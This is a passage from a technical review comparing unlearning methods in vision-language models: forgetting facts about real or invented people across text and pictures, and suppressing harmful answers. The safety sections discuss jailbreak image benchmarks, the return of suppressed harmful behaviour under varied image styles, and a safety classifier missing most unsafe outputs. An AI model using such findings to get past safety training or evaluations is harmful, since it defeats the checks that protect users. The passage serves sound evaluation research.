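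The largest loss was on ScienceQA, which includes some questions without pictures. After gradient ascent, the score fell from 74.3% to 68.5%, whichever input Liu and colleagues used for unlearning. The table covers only the LoRA versions, and full fine-tuning damaged the Retain Set more. Some of the score changes are also noise. After text-only gradient ascent, the MathVision score rose from 49.0% to 53.3%. Every MathVision score in the table is a multiple of 1/304, so the gain is probably 13 questions.

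### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Qwen3-VL may have learned about Taylor Swift from text, from captioned photographs or from both. To control the source of a model's knowledge, Wen, Huang and colleagues invented 100 people in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. For each person, they generated 100 portraits and 100 written descriptions for training, plus one more portrait and description for testing. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to name the people from either portraits only or descriptions only.

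This task differs from UNLINK-VL. The text describes what someone looks like, for instance a Nigerian man in a pink shirt, and the model has to recall the person's name. In both versions, the model has to recognise someone from their appearance.

During learning, the names carried over only partly between descriptions and portraits, and the amount again depended on the direction. In experiments where the models also learned a favourite number for each person, models taught from descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions, but only 35% to 36% of people from portraits. Models taught from portraits named everyone correctly from new portraits, and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 scored higher in both modalities, but the share that carried over stayed about the same.

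For the unlearning, Wen and colleagues first tried gradient ascent, which was hard to tune and badly damaged the model. They switched to relabelling, which gives every person a completely different name and continues training. The measure of forgetting is the relative drop in how often the model gives the original name. They plot the results without giving figures in the text, but the pattern is clear:

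| Learned from | Unlearned with | What happened to the original names |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Both scores fell by similar proportions |
| Portraits | Portraits | Both scores fell by similar proportions |
| Portraits | Descriptions | The description score fell, and the portrait score barely moved |
| Descriptions | Portraits | The portrait score fell clearly more than the description score |

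So unlearning a name in the modality where the model first learned it caused forgetting in both modalities. Otherwise, the forgetting was mostly limited to the modality used for unlearning.

This rule does not fit UNLINK-VL well. Models probably learn famous people's birthplaces mainly from text, because few photographs come with that information. If the rule applied, text-only unlearning should have carried over to pictures, and text-image unlearning should have been mostly limited to pictures. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse.

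The difference may come from what the models had to forget. Relabelling replaces the link between an appearance and a name, whereas UNLINK-VL targets facts about subjects the model can already recognise. Gemma-3 had also learned its 100 names only recently, and Chew and colleagues found that newly taught knowledge is much easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

The favourite-number results suggest that adding a fact can work differently from removing one. Wen and colleagues taught the model to name people from portraits and separately taught it, in text, each named person's favourite number. When shown a portrait, the model gave the right number 65% of the time, so it could usually get from a face to a fact added in text. When they used descriptions instead of portraits, it gave the right number only 11% of the time, although it could match descriptions to names and names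 to numbers almost perfectly.

### Earlier comparisons with invented people

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) introduced one of the two benchmarks that made the first comparisons of this kind. The benchmark has profiles of 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with text-only questions and questions about pictures. Text-only unlearning worked better on questions that required a written answer, while unlearning with pictures worked better on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The paper concludes that feeding an existing method a different type of input is not enough. Doing so often left knowledge in the other modality and damaged text-only answers that should have stayed intact.

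According to Balaji and Ren, good results on written answers helped make text-only unlearning a common default. UNLINK-VL suggests that this kind of unlearning carries over poorly to pictures. The MLLMU-Bench result is also weak support for the default, because Kwon, Kim and colleagues later found that LLaVA-1.5-7B had hardly learned about the invented people in the first place.

The other early benchmark, CLEAR, takes 200 invented authors from TOFU, a text-only unlearning benchmark, and adds generated portraits of them. In its comparison of 11 methods, unlearning both modalities together worked better than unlearning either alone. However, *MMUnlearner* (2025) reports that portraits of the same author do not look consistent enough. A model's knowledge of the faces can therefore be unstable, which makes the unlearning results hard to predict.

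In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UMU-Bench*, compared text-only, text-image and mixed unlearning directly. *UMU-Bench* again has 500 invented and 153 real people, and the tests use LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people in the forget set. Each single-modality method worked best on its own kind of question, and the mixed version improved both, according to the *UMU-Bench* slides. The mixed objective can give the two modalities different weights:

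$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_M.$$

Here $L_T$ is the unlearning loss on text-only questions and $L_M$ the loss on text-image questions. Balanced weights gave more even forgetting, while extreme ratios made training unstable. Mixed training is the obvious remedy for the poor transfer in UNLINK-VL, but Liu and colleagues did not test it, so its effect on their 250 real subjects is unknown.

### Forgetting the face instead of the fact

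A result from *PPU-Bench*, a benchmark about real people, seems to contradict UNLINK-VL. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 12,167 facts about 500 public figures from Wikipedia and wrote a text-only and a text-image question for each. They kept only facts that Qwen3-VL-8B already knew reasonably well. They define the forget set through the text-image questions, so their main comparison corresponds to M→M and M→T.

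The facts the model had to forget differed by setting. In complete unlearning, it had to forget everything about some people and keep everything about the rest. In selective unlearning, it had to forget sensitive facts about each person, such as health problems and legal cases, and keep the ordinary ones. In personalised unlearning, three language models predicted which facts each person would want removed, and the forget set contained the facts that at least two of the models selected.

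The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy on the facts to forget after unlearning with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The last row shows results with an added term, described below.

| Facts to forget | Text-image, before and after | Text-only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about 30% of the people | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
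| Sensitive facts about each person | 65.3% → 34.8% | 60.2% → 31.2% |
| Facts each person might want removed | 62.5% → 58.9% | 57.5% → 52.7% |
| The same, with the boundary term | 62.5% → 23.5% | 57.5% → 32.3% |

After complete unlearning, the model failed nearly all the picture questions but answered the text-only ones as well as before. Gemma-3-12B's picture accuracy similarly fell from 62.7% to 10.7%, while its text accuracy stayed near 63%. Selective unlearning with the same method lowered both scores by about 30 points.

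The retain set probably explains this. In complete unlearning, the model never has to answer questions about the faces in the forget set, so it can meet the objective by no longer linking those faces to anyone, or by declining to answer whenever it is shown one. The facts can remain in the model. In selective unlearning, the model still has to give Marlon Brando's occupation when shown his picture, so it has to keep recognising him, and the training has to act on the sensitive facts themselves. In one printed reply that fits this account, the model was asked what the person in the picture supported in 1963. It correctly named Brando but wrongly denied that he had taken a public position on civil rights.

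Guang and colleagues conclude that complete unlearning mainly suppresses visual identity, and their tests with new photographs support this. Gemma-3-12B had partly learned to fail on particular photographs. When it was shown unseen pictures of the forgotten people, the word overlap between its free answers and the true ones rose by about 250%. If the starting score was the 0.10 in their main results, it rose to about 0.35, over half of the original 0.64.

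We can't tell from the scores whether the model failed to recognise these people or declined to answer. Each multiple-choice question has four options, including "I don't know" or "None of the above". A model that had lost the information and guessed would score about 25%, so 14.0% suggests that it often chose to abstain. Asking the model "Who is this?" would help settle this, but Guang and colleagues report no separate recognition test.

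Their boundary term pushes the method towards individual facts. For each person, it compares a fact to forget, $f$, with a fact to keep, $r$:

$$L_{\text{boundary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big)\big].$$

$\ell$ is the average per-token negative log-probability of the true answer, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. With a margin $m$ of 1.5, the loss stays above zero until the answer to forget is about 4.5 times less probable per token than the answer to keep. A general failure to recognise the person would raise $\ell$ for both answers and leave the difference unchanged. With this term, forgetting became much stronger in both modalities, and accuracy on the retained facts stayed within a point of its original level.

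Training on pictures can also damage text-only answers while leaving picture answers mostly intact. Guang and colleagues tested a variant of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. On Gemma-3-12B, selective unlearning with this method cut the word overlap of text-only answers from 0.645 to 0.016, while picture answers fell only from 0.584 to 0.543. Text-only answers about retained facts also fell, from 0.753 to 0.115. The model still chose the right option for 64% of the text-only questions on the forget set, so it had not lost the facts, but it had mostly stopped writing usable answers when there was no picture.

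### A copyright benchmark

Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, studied the removal of copyrighted material. They invented 20 characters and logos to avoid using real companies' property, and generated pictures of each in many forms, such as an action figure or a print on a T-shirt. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and a smaller LLaVA model on the material, then applied five unlearning methods to 5% of the training data. Their questions cover the same attributes by name and by picture.

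Gradient ascent, and a version of it with a similar penalty on the retain set, removed more from text-only answers than from picture answers. Kwon, Yun and Kim suggest that these methods cut the link between the name and the facts but leave much of the link between the picture and the facts intact. Gradient difference and DPO showed almost no gap between modalities, but only because they removed very little from either. On the larger model, 92.5% and 88.8% of the key words from the true answers still appeared after unlearning.

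The researchers' explanation for DPO is less convincing. They infer that the model learned to refuse because its answers score as very dissimilar in meaning to the true answers. But the model still reproduced 88.8% of the key words, which it could not have done if it mostly refused. Methods that score high on this measure also tend to retain the most key words, so a high score may indicate similarity instead. The gap between text and pictures does not depend on this measure, but it may depend on very few subjects. If the researchers split the data by subject, 5% of the 20 subjects is a single character or logo.

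### Why the studies disagree

In every study that compares unlearning inputs directly, forgetting is usually strongest for the kind of input that the developers used to produce it. UNLINK-VL, UMU-Bench and the mismatched cases of Wen and colleagues all show this, although they use different models, facts and methods. A good result in T→T therefore says little about T→M. The studies disagree about how far unlearning with pictures reaches into text:

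| Study | What the model unlearned from pictures | Effect on text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| UNLINK-VL | Facts about 250 real subjects | About 60% of the relative drop on pictures |
| PPU-Bench, complete | Everything about some real people | Almost none, with gradient difference |
| PPU-Bench, selective | Some facts about each real person | As large as on pictures, with gradient difference |
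| Wen and colleagues | Names learned from portraits | Similar to the effect on portraits |
| Wen and colleagues | Names learned from descriptions | Clearly weaker than on portraits |

The two PPU-Bench rows use the same model and method, so the choice of what to forget and what to keep can alone change the result from almost no transfer to nearly full transfer. UNLINK-VL resembles the complete setting, in that the model should forget all the collected facts about each target, but it found substantial transfer. One likely reason is that its methods have no retain term. Gradient difference has one, which trains the model to keep answering questions about other people and so favors a narrow change, such as ignoring certain faces. Without a retain term, the weights can change more broadly, and answers to text questions get worse too.

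The NPO results in PPU-Bench partly support this. Complete unlearning with NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the word overlap of text-only answers about the targets from 0.748 to 0.613. It lowered the score for people the model should have remembered by almost the same amount, from 0.755 to 0.627, so the loss was general. In UNLINK-VL, NPO from pictures to text had a targeted effect of about 10 points on top of the general damage, and the missing retain term alone does not explain that effect. The two papers also used different training material, and NPO often produced broken text in PPU-Bench, so the comparison is inconclusive.

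The copyright benchmark differs again because its data include both text and picture questions. Pictures were still the easier way to get an answer after unlearning, which suggests that mixed training does not always close the gap. CLEAR and UMU-Bench found that mixed training helps, but all three benchmarks taught the model about invented subjects shortly before removing them. A test on facts from a model's original training, with and without retained facts about the same people, would show whether mixed unlearning works where text-only unlearning failed.

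All of these question sets mainly start with a subject and ask for a fact about it. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* argues that existing benchmarks also fail to test whether someone can identify the person by combining separate clues. A model that no longer gives Taylor Swift's birthplace from her name or her photograph might still name her when asked which singer comes from West Reading. Results for facts may not apply to behaviour, since Balaji and Ren cite earlier work in which text-only gradient ascent made models much harder to attack through pictures.

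## Does text-only unlearning of harmful behaviour also work on images?

Safety teams usually want to remove a behaviour, such as giving instructions for building weapons, rather than a list of facts. Harmful requests are much easier to collect as text than as pictures, so training on text alone would save a lot of work if it were enough. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued that it should be enough because, in the LLaVA design, every input passes through the backbone, which writes the answer. If training stops the backbone from producing harmful answers, it should do so whether the request is text or a picture.

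The Taylor Swift example shows the weak point in this argument, because changing the shared weights affected questions that used her name but not those that used her photograph.

### The first test

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B with LoRA on the backbone only, and froze the encoder and projector. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{keep}}.$$

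The first term is gradient ascent on harmful answers. The second trains the model to refuse the same requests. The third grows as the model's outputs on harmless prompts diverge from the original model's.

One version used only text. Another used FigStep, a small set of images of harmful requests written as text. A third dropped the gradient ascent and trained the model to refuse requests from JailBreakV, a larger and more varied set with pictures. The table shows how often LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe. The last two columns give results for sets of harmful requests that use pictures.

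| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Text-only unlearning | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning with FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusal training with JailBreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

LLaVA-1.6 gave similar results. Three volunteers who rated LLaVA-1.5's answers without knowing which version produced them also found a large drop in harmful answers on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 92% to 7.7% after text-only unlearning. The model could still interpret images, since its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs was 68.5%, compared with 68.2% before.

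Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with pictures has no added benefit over text-only unlearning and takes about six times as long. The difference in running time is clear (14.7 hours against 2.2), but the comparison of results is unfair because the picture dataset, FigStep, covers much less than the text data, as they acknowledge. Refusal training on more varied pictures did almost as well as text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. The experiment shows that unlearning with broad text data can work better than unlearning with narrow picture data.

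### Other architectures, and the reverse direction

Balaji, Ren and colleagues used the same three-term loss on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, and tested transfer in both directions. They scored each answer both by whether it lacked a standard refusal phrase and by whether LlamaGuard classified it as unsafe.

| Unlearned with | Tested with | Model | No refusal phrase | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
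| Text | FigStep images | LLaVA | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% |
| Text | FigStep images | InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0.0% |
| Text | FigStep images | IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Images | Text requests | LLaVA | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| Images | Text requests | InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| Images | Text requests | IDEFICS | 100.0% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

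Transfer from text to images looks almost complete, but FigStep is an easy test of it because the model only has to read the request in the image. IDEFICS gave almost no unsafe answers to these images before unlearning, so its LlamaGuard score could hardly fall. Balaji and colleagues also did not test whether the text-trained models could still answer harmless questions about pictures, so a model that refused every image containing text would pass. The photograph questions of Chakraborty and colleagues make it unlikely that LLaVA lost its general ability to interpret images, but the other two models had no such check.

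When Balaji and colleagues showed the text-trained models requests printed in more varied styles, 58% to 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and LlamaGuard classified 16% to 39% as unsafe. They take this as evidence that the suppressed behaviour came back, but they give no scores for the original models on these images, so the share that came back is unknown. Most of the percentages also cannot come from the 90 images they describe, though they would fit 104. Even so, the results show that a near-zero score on one style of image does not guarantee safety on another.

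Transfer from images to text varied more between models. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to how each model connects images to its backbone, but their data include what appears to be a second run with the same settings. In that run, IDEFICS failed to refuse 4.2% of the text requests, compared with 31.9% in the other. LLaVA's result hardly changed, at 44.4%. The weak transfer in LLaVA seems real, while the IDEFICS figure could be due to chance. The test has only 72 text requests, and some are phrased academically or indirectly, which may make it harder than FigStep. That alone could make transfer look better from text to images than from images to text.

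The second run was part of an experiment on which component to train, and that experiment best supports the argument about the shared backbone. Balaji and colleagues used picture data to train only the layers that feed image features into IDEFICS's language model. The share of answers without a refusal fell from 76.5% to 3.5% on pictures but stayed at 100% on text. Training only the backbone lowered it to 0.0% on pictures and 4.2% on text. A change outside the backbone can therefore suppress a behaviour for pictures alone, but in this experiment suppressing it for both pictures and text took a change in the backbone.

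They also tried training only certain parts of the backbone. Their method, CrossInf, uses a few examples from the other modality to estimate which parts most affect both. For LLaVA, it cut unsafe answers to text requests from 13.9% to 1.4%, as measured by LlamaGuard, but answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. Many of these answers were neither refusals nor useful. One was a suggestion to look on the internet, followed by seven repetitions. The 1.4% is probably too low because LlamaGuard missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that human raters judged unsafe.

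### Which mix of text and pictures works best?

The two studies compared text and picture data that came from different sources. *Words Before Pixels* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it uses the same VLGuard examples in text-image, image-only and text-only form. In the text-only form, a one-sentence caption replaces the picture. The study used NPO with a retain term and tested every model on the original kind of input, a picture with a question.

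Its main score is the share of unsafe requests that the model either refuses or answers with something irrelevant. On safe requests, the same kind of answer counts against the model, and a second score measures how often its answer matches the reference. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Forget set | Unsafe: refused or irrelevant | Safe: refused or irrelevant | Safe: matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|
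| No unlearning | 28.7% | 10.6% | 66.3% |
| 1,000 text-image | 35.3% | 15.9% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 341 image-only | 35.5% | 21.5% | 63.3% |
| 500 text-image and 1,000 text-only | 97.5% | 35.1% | 54.8% |

The largest effect came from a text-heavy mix, but that mix also had the most examples. When each forget set had 341 examples, text-only training still did best, but by a much smaller margin, scoring 47.6% against 32.6% for text-image and 35.5% for image-only. The image-only result may not show how well images work for unlearning, because the answers the model had to forget in that set were neutral descriptions of the image. Making such descriptions less likely does little to train the model to stop answering unsafe requests.

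*Words Before Pixels* also reports that text-only training can weaken visual grounding, the model's use of the picture in its answers. In the table, the model matches fewer reference answers on safe questions after text-only training than after text-image training, but the difference nearly disappears with 341 examples of each (65.2% against 65.4%). On the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, in runs that also converted the retain set, text-only training suppressed more unsafe answers than text-image training (89.9% against 65.1%) and matched slightly more reference answers (82.1% against 81.4%). Text-only training may therefore damage grounding, but this is far from certain.

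The paper's own method, ModRoute, converts only some examples to text. For each one, it calculates how sensitive the loss $\ell$ is to the $n$ pixel values $v_k$ of the picture:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_k}\right|.$$

The examples with the highest $G$ become text-only, and the rest keep their pictures. The idea is to avoid large updates driven by pixels while keeping some training on real images. The paper combines its three scores into one:

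$$S = 0.6\,U + 0.2\,M + 0.2\,(1 - R),$$

where $U$ is the share of unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly, $R$ is the same share for safe requests, and $M$ is the share of safe answers that match the reference. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Best run reported | Average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ModRoute, half converted | 0.847 | 0.814 |
| Random choice, three-quarters converted | 0.826 | 0.693 |
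| All text-only | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| All text-image | 0.524 | 0.520 |

The random method's scores varied widely between seeds, so its best run was lucky. In the individual LLaVA runs with ModRoute or random conversion, the share of unsafe requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly was either below 55% or above 96%. In these runs the model seems to switch abruptly from answering about half of the unsafe requests to answering hardly any, and ModRoute may mainly make that switch more reliable.

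### Is an irrelevant answer a safe one?

If a model can no longer read the picture, its answer may have nothing to do with the request, and $U$ counts that as a success. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which also uses VLGuard and LLaVA-1.5-7B, shows how much this can matter by counting refusals and irrelevant answers separately. One of the methods it uses, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for unsafe inputs towards a random vector.

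| Training | Unsafe | Irrelevant | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 46.4% | 51.1% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 94.0% | 4.8% |

All three trained models would score above 97% in *Words Before Pixels*, although one nearly always refuses and another nearly always changes the subject. Even the original model would score about 36%. A model that gives irrelevant answers may still be able to interpret images. After RMU, accuracy on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, fell only from 78.5% to 77.0%.

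The composite score does little to penalise a model that stops making sense altogether. If every answer is irrelevant, $U$ and $R$ are both 1, $M$ is 0, and the composite is 0.6, which beats both the text-only and the text-image results for LLaVA. InternVL3-8B, another open VLM, came close to this after text-image unlearning. It scored 0.598 while refusing or giving irrelevant answers to almost every safe request.

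The separate scores on safe examples catch such a collapse. ModRoute's best LLaVA run matched the reference on 61.2% of safe questions, compared with 66.3% for the original model, so the model could still interpret images. But it refused or missed the point of 30.5% of safe requests, almost three times the original rate. *SafeEraser* (2025) calls this side effect over-forgetting and adds a loss term that reduced its measure of the problem by 79.5%.

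The match with the reference is the better of the two safe scores for detecting lost vision, because the relevance judge is instructed not to penalise factual errors. A model that invents a plausible scene can therefore still pass the relevance check.

Neither score rules out a narrower loss, in which the model still recognises the objects in safe pictures but no longer recognises a weapon. This matters because, by the paper's estimate, more than 70% of the unsafe examples pair a harmless question with an unsafe picture, so the model can identify the danger only from the picture. Testers could ask the model to name the objects in the unsafe pictures. If it names a weapon but refuses to explain how to build it, the training has suppressed the behaviour without removing recognition.

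### Why would behaviour carry over better than facts?

Text-only unlearning removed at least 90% of LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers in both of Chakraborty and colleagues' image tests, but at most 14% of the correct answers about pictured subjects in UNLINK-VL. This is partly because reading a printed request is easier than recognising a face. But text-only unlearning also worked on Jailbreak in Pieces, which includes requests about pictured objects.

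Harmful requests all call for a refusal, whereas each fact has its own answer. This may be another reason the results differ, but a shared response is not enough for unlearning to carry over to pictures. The refusal training in UNLINK-VL also taught one stock reply, and it carried over about as poorly as the other methods.

The breadth of the change seems a better explanation. Harmful requests on many topics have something in common, and a model can learn to refuse anything that shares it, including an image of a dangerous object. Forgetting Taylor Swift's birthplace requires a change that affects only her. The results in UNLINK-VL fit this account, because the general damage from text-only unlearning carried over to images but almost none of the targeted forgetting did.

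The weight changes that Balaji and colleagues measured are compatible with this. Text and picture unlearning both changed the last layers of the backbone most, and in LLaVA, text unlearning barely altered the internal vectors for pictures. They infer that text unlearning changed whether the model answers, but not how it processes the image. Nobody has made the same measurements for facts about real people, so these results can't show that breadth makes the difference.

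Earlier safety training is a competing explanation. Before any unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 refused about half of the harmful text requests, so unlearning may only have strengthened the backbone's existing tendency to refuse. None of these experiments distinguishes this explanation from breadth.

*Words Before Pixels* found that text-only unlearning of facts can carry over to pictures, which complicates the contrast between behaviour and facts. It used invented people from FIUBench and replaced every picture in the training data with text. When the model was then shown the faces, its recall of the facts to forget had fallen from 0.90 to 0.65, and its recall of the facts to keep from 0.93 to 0.86. Training with the pictures gave 0.68 and 0.73, so the text-only version did less damage to the facts to keep. However, the model had only just learned these facts, and Chew and colleagues found that such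 facts are easier to remove.

A harmless behaviour would make a cleaner test. Researchers could use text to train one copy of a model to decline all questions about food and another to decline questions about a single dish, with equal numbers of examples. If broader refusals transfer better to images, the first copy should also decline questions about photographs of food, while the second should still answer questions about a photograph of the dish. Repeating the test on a backbone without safety training would show how much the result depends on an existing tendency to refuse.

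## What else does unlearning damage, and in which modality?

A model that has stopped answering questions about Taylor Swift may also have become worse at other things. It may get other singers' birthplaces wrong, overlook details in photographs, or repeat a word until it reaches its output limit. Each kind of damage needs its own test, and most of these tests need a version for each modality, because the damage, like the forgetting, can be limited to one.

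| What may suffer | Test in text | Test with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Questions that name related subjects | The same questions with photographs |
| General perception | None, but a caption in place of the picture serves as a control | Questions about new scenes, such as RealWorldQA |
| General language | MMLU or GSM8K | The same problems printed in an image |
| Reasoning | Written problems, with each step of the solution checked | Problems with diagrams, checked the same way |
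| Fluency | Share of free answers that are broken or repetitive | The same count for questions with pictures |
| Link between image and text | The named version of each matched pair, as a control | "Who is this?" |

It makes sense to check fluency first, because a model that can't finish a sentence will fail every other test that requires a free-form answer. A tester can detect damage to the link between image and text only by comparing several results. For example, a model with this damage describes a photograph of Taylor Swift correctly and answers a question that names her, but cannot say who is in the photograph.

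Some researchers try to break exactly that link and leave everything else alone.

### Changing only the weights that matter for the face

*MMUnlearner* sets three conditions for forgetting a person. The model should fail questions that include a picture of the person, still answer questions about other things in pictures, and still answer text-only questions about the person. To meet these conditions, the method limits which weights the forgetting loss can change.

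The method first measures how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects two sets of questions. The target set $T$ contains the picture questions to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text-only questions about the same people, and questions of both kinds about everyone else. A weight is open to the forgetting loss only if

$$\frac{(\partial L_T/\partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial L_P/\partial \theta_i)^2} \geq 1,$$

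where $L_T$ and $L_P$ are the original model's losses on the two sets. If a weight has a gradient of 0.3 on the target set and 0.1 on the preserved set, the ratio is 9 and the forgetting loss may change it. With the two gradients swapped, the ratio is 1/9 and the weight is protected. Training then combines gradient ascent on the open weights with ordinary training on the retain set.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on the invented people to be forgotten in MLLMU-Bench from 45.8% to 31.2% with pictures and from 38.4% to 34.2% in text. Gradient difference was worse at both forgetting with pictures and preserving accuracy in text, ending at 40.0% and 33.6%. In one printed example, all four comparison methods left the model still calling Anika Graves, an invented architect, an architect when shown her portrait, but getting her year of birth wrong in text, even though the methods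 had trained on picture questions. After MMUnlearner, the model gave the right year and called the woman in the portrait a marine biologist.

The mask is calculated partly from text-only questions, which the comparison methods did not use, so some of the advantage may come from the extra data.

### Training only the visual parts

A simpler way to protect text-only answers is to freeze the backbone, as Wang and colleagues do in their work on visual knowledge distillation. But the model can then lose visual ability more generally. When they trained only the encoder and projector, with no further safeguard, picture accuracy on MLLMU-Bench fell from 45.8% to 15.8% for the people to forget, from 45.2% to 20.5% for the people to keep, and from 47.4% to 19.8% for real celebrities.

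Their remedy uses the original model as a teacher. For pictures of people to keep, the projector's output should stay close to what it was before:

$$L_{\text{VKD}} = \lVert f - t \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the output of the model in training and $t$ the output of the original. The signal acts directly on the visual parts, whereas a loss on the final answer has to travel back through the whole frozen backbone. Together with a mask like MMUnlearner's and the removal of some neurons, this brought picture accuracy for the people to keep back to 45.0%, while accuracy for the people to forget was 29.8%.

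Because the backbone was frozen in this experiment, text-only answers should have stayed exactly the same, but the unprotected run lowered text accuracy on the people to be forgotten from 38.4% to 24.0%. MMUnlearner reports a similar fall, from 38.4% to 33.0%, when training changed only the vision encoder. Perhaps the testers attached an image to the "text-only" questions, or something besides the visual parts changed. A developer who freezes the backbone can easily check for this by asking the same text-only questions before and after training, with the model always choosing its most probable token. Apart from tiny rounding effects, any difference in the answers means that the test or the training differs from its description.

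### The null-space method, step by step

In a later method from the same team, text-only scores do stay fixed. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) again freezes the backbone, but also restricts the directions in which the visual parts can change.

First, they run the original model on pictures of the people to keep and record the vectors that enter each visual layer. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and $n$ rows in all, they calculate

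$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these pictures use most. The pictures hardly use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and the method's "null space" is the span of those eigenvectors.

Next, they add LoRA matrices to each layer, so an input $x$ produces $Wx + BAx$. The rows of $A$ are the little-used directions, and training changes only $B$. For a picture of a person the model should still remember, $Ax$ is close to zero, so $BAx$ has little effect whatever $B$ becomes.

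In a made-up example with two dimensions, pictures of people to keep give vectors near (5, 0.1), and a picture of the person to forget gives (5, 2). The little-used direction is the second one, so $A = (0, 1)$. Then $Ax$ is about 0.1 for the people to keep and 2 for the person to forget, so the same $B$ moves the output for the person to forget about 20 times as far. If the person to forget looked much like the others and also gave (5, 0.1), the method could hardly change how the model represents that person.

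Training then has to decide where to move the picture of the person to forget. Let $z$ be the average of its vectors after the visual parts, $z_0$ the same average in the original model, $k$ the stored averages for earlier pictures, and $s$ a scaled cosine similarity. The loss

$$L_{\text{push}} = -\log \frac{\sum_k e^{s(z,k)}}{e^{s(z,z_0)} + \sum_k e^{s(z,k)}}$$

falls as $z$ becomes less like its old self and more like the other pictures. A second term pulls $z$ towards the average picture of the people to keep. Two more terms keep those people's own vectors in place and train the model to go on answering questions about them.

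The next table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on UMU-Bench. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set, and MANU removes neurons.

| Method | Forget, picture | Forget, text | Retain, picture | Retain, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 53.7 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 66.4 |
| Gradient difference | 54.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 65.1 |
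| KL minimisation | 50.0 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 67.6 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 62.7 |
| MANU | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 46.0 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| Null-space method | 44.2 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 69.5 |

The text scores did not change because the backbone was frozen, and any method that trained only the visual parts should match them. The null-space method's achievement is its selectivity on pictures, where scores fell by 31.8 points for the people to forget and only 1.9 points for the people to keep. Gradient ascent lowered the picture scores by 22.3 and 17.2 points, respectively, so most of its apparent forgetting from pictures was general damage. The same run was far more selective in text, with losses of 24.0 and 3.1 points.

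In this test by a rival team, MMUnlearner lowered scores on the people to forget by about 30 points in both modalities, although it is designed to keep the text answers. Its one-sided result on MLLMU-Bench therefore didn't hold in this test.

The null-space method also did worse on Qwen2-VL-7B, where picture accuracy fell by 21.6 points for the people to forget, 8.5 for the people to keep, and 11.9 for real celebrities (from 48.0% to 36.1%). Every other method in the comparison left the celebrity score even lower. The celebrity loss may occur because the protected directions come from pictures in the retain set, which contains invented people, so nothing directly protects the features that identify celebrities. Accuracy on text-only questions about the same celebrities did not fall.

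The null space may matter less than the name suggests. When Wang and colleagues replaced the little-used directions with random ones on MLLMU-Bench, accuracy with pictures rose from 29.6% to 32.4% for the people to forget and fell from 45.0% to 43.6% for the people to keep. The other loss terms had a larger effect. Accuracy for the people to keep was 31.5% with the push term alone, and adding the remaining terms raised it to 43.2% without the null space.

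Such small differences may be noise. Most of LLaVA's scores on this benchmark's picture questions about the people to be forgotten are multiples of 0.8, which fits a test of 125 questions. If so, the null-space method's lead over MMUnlearner, 29.6% against 31.2%, is a difference of two questions.

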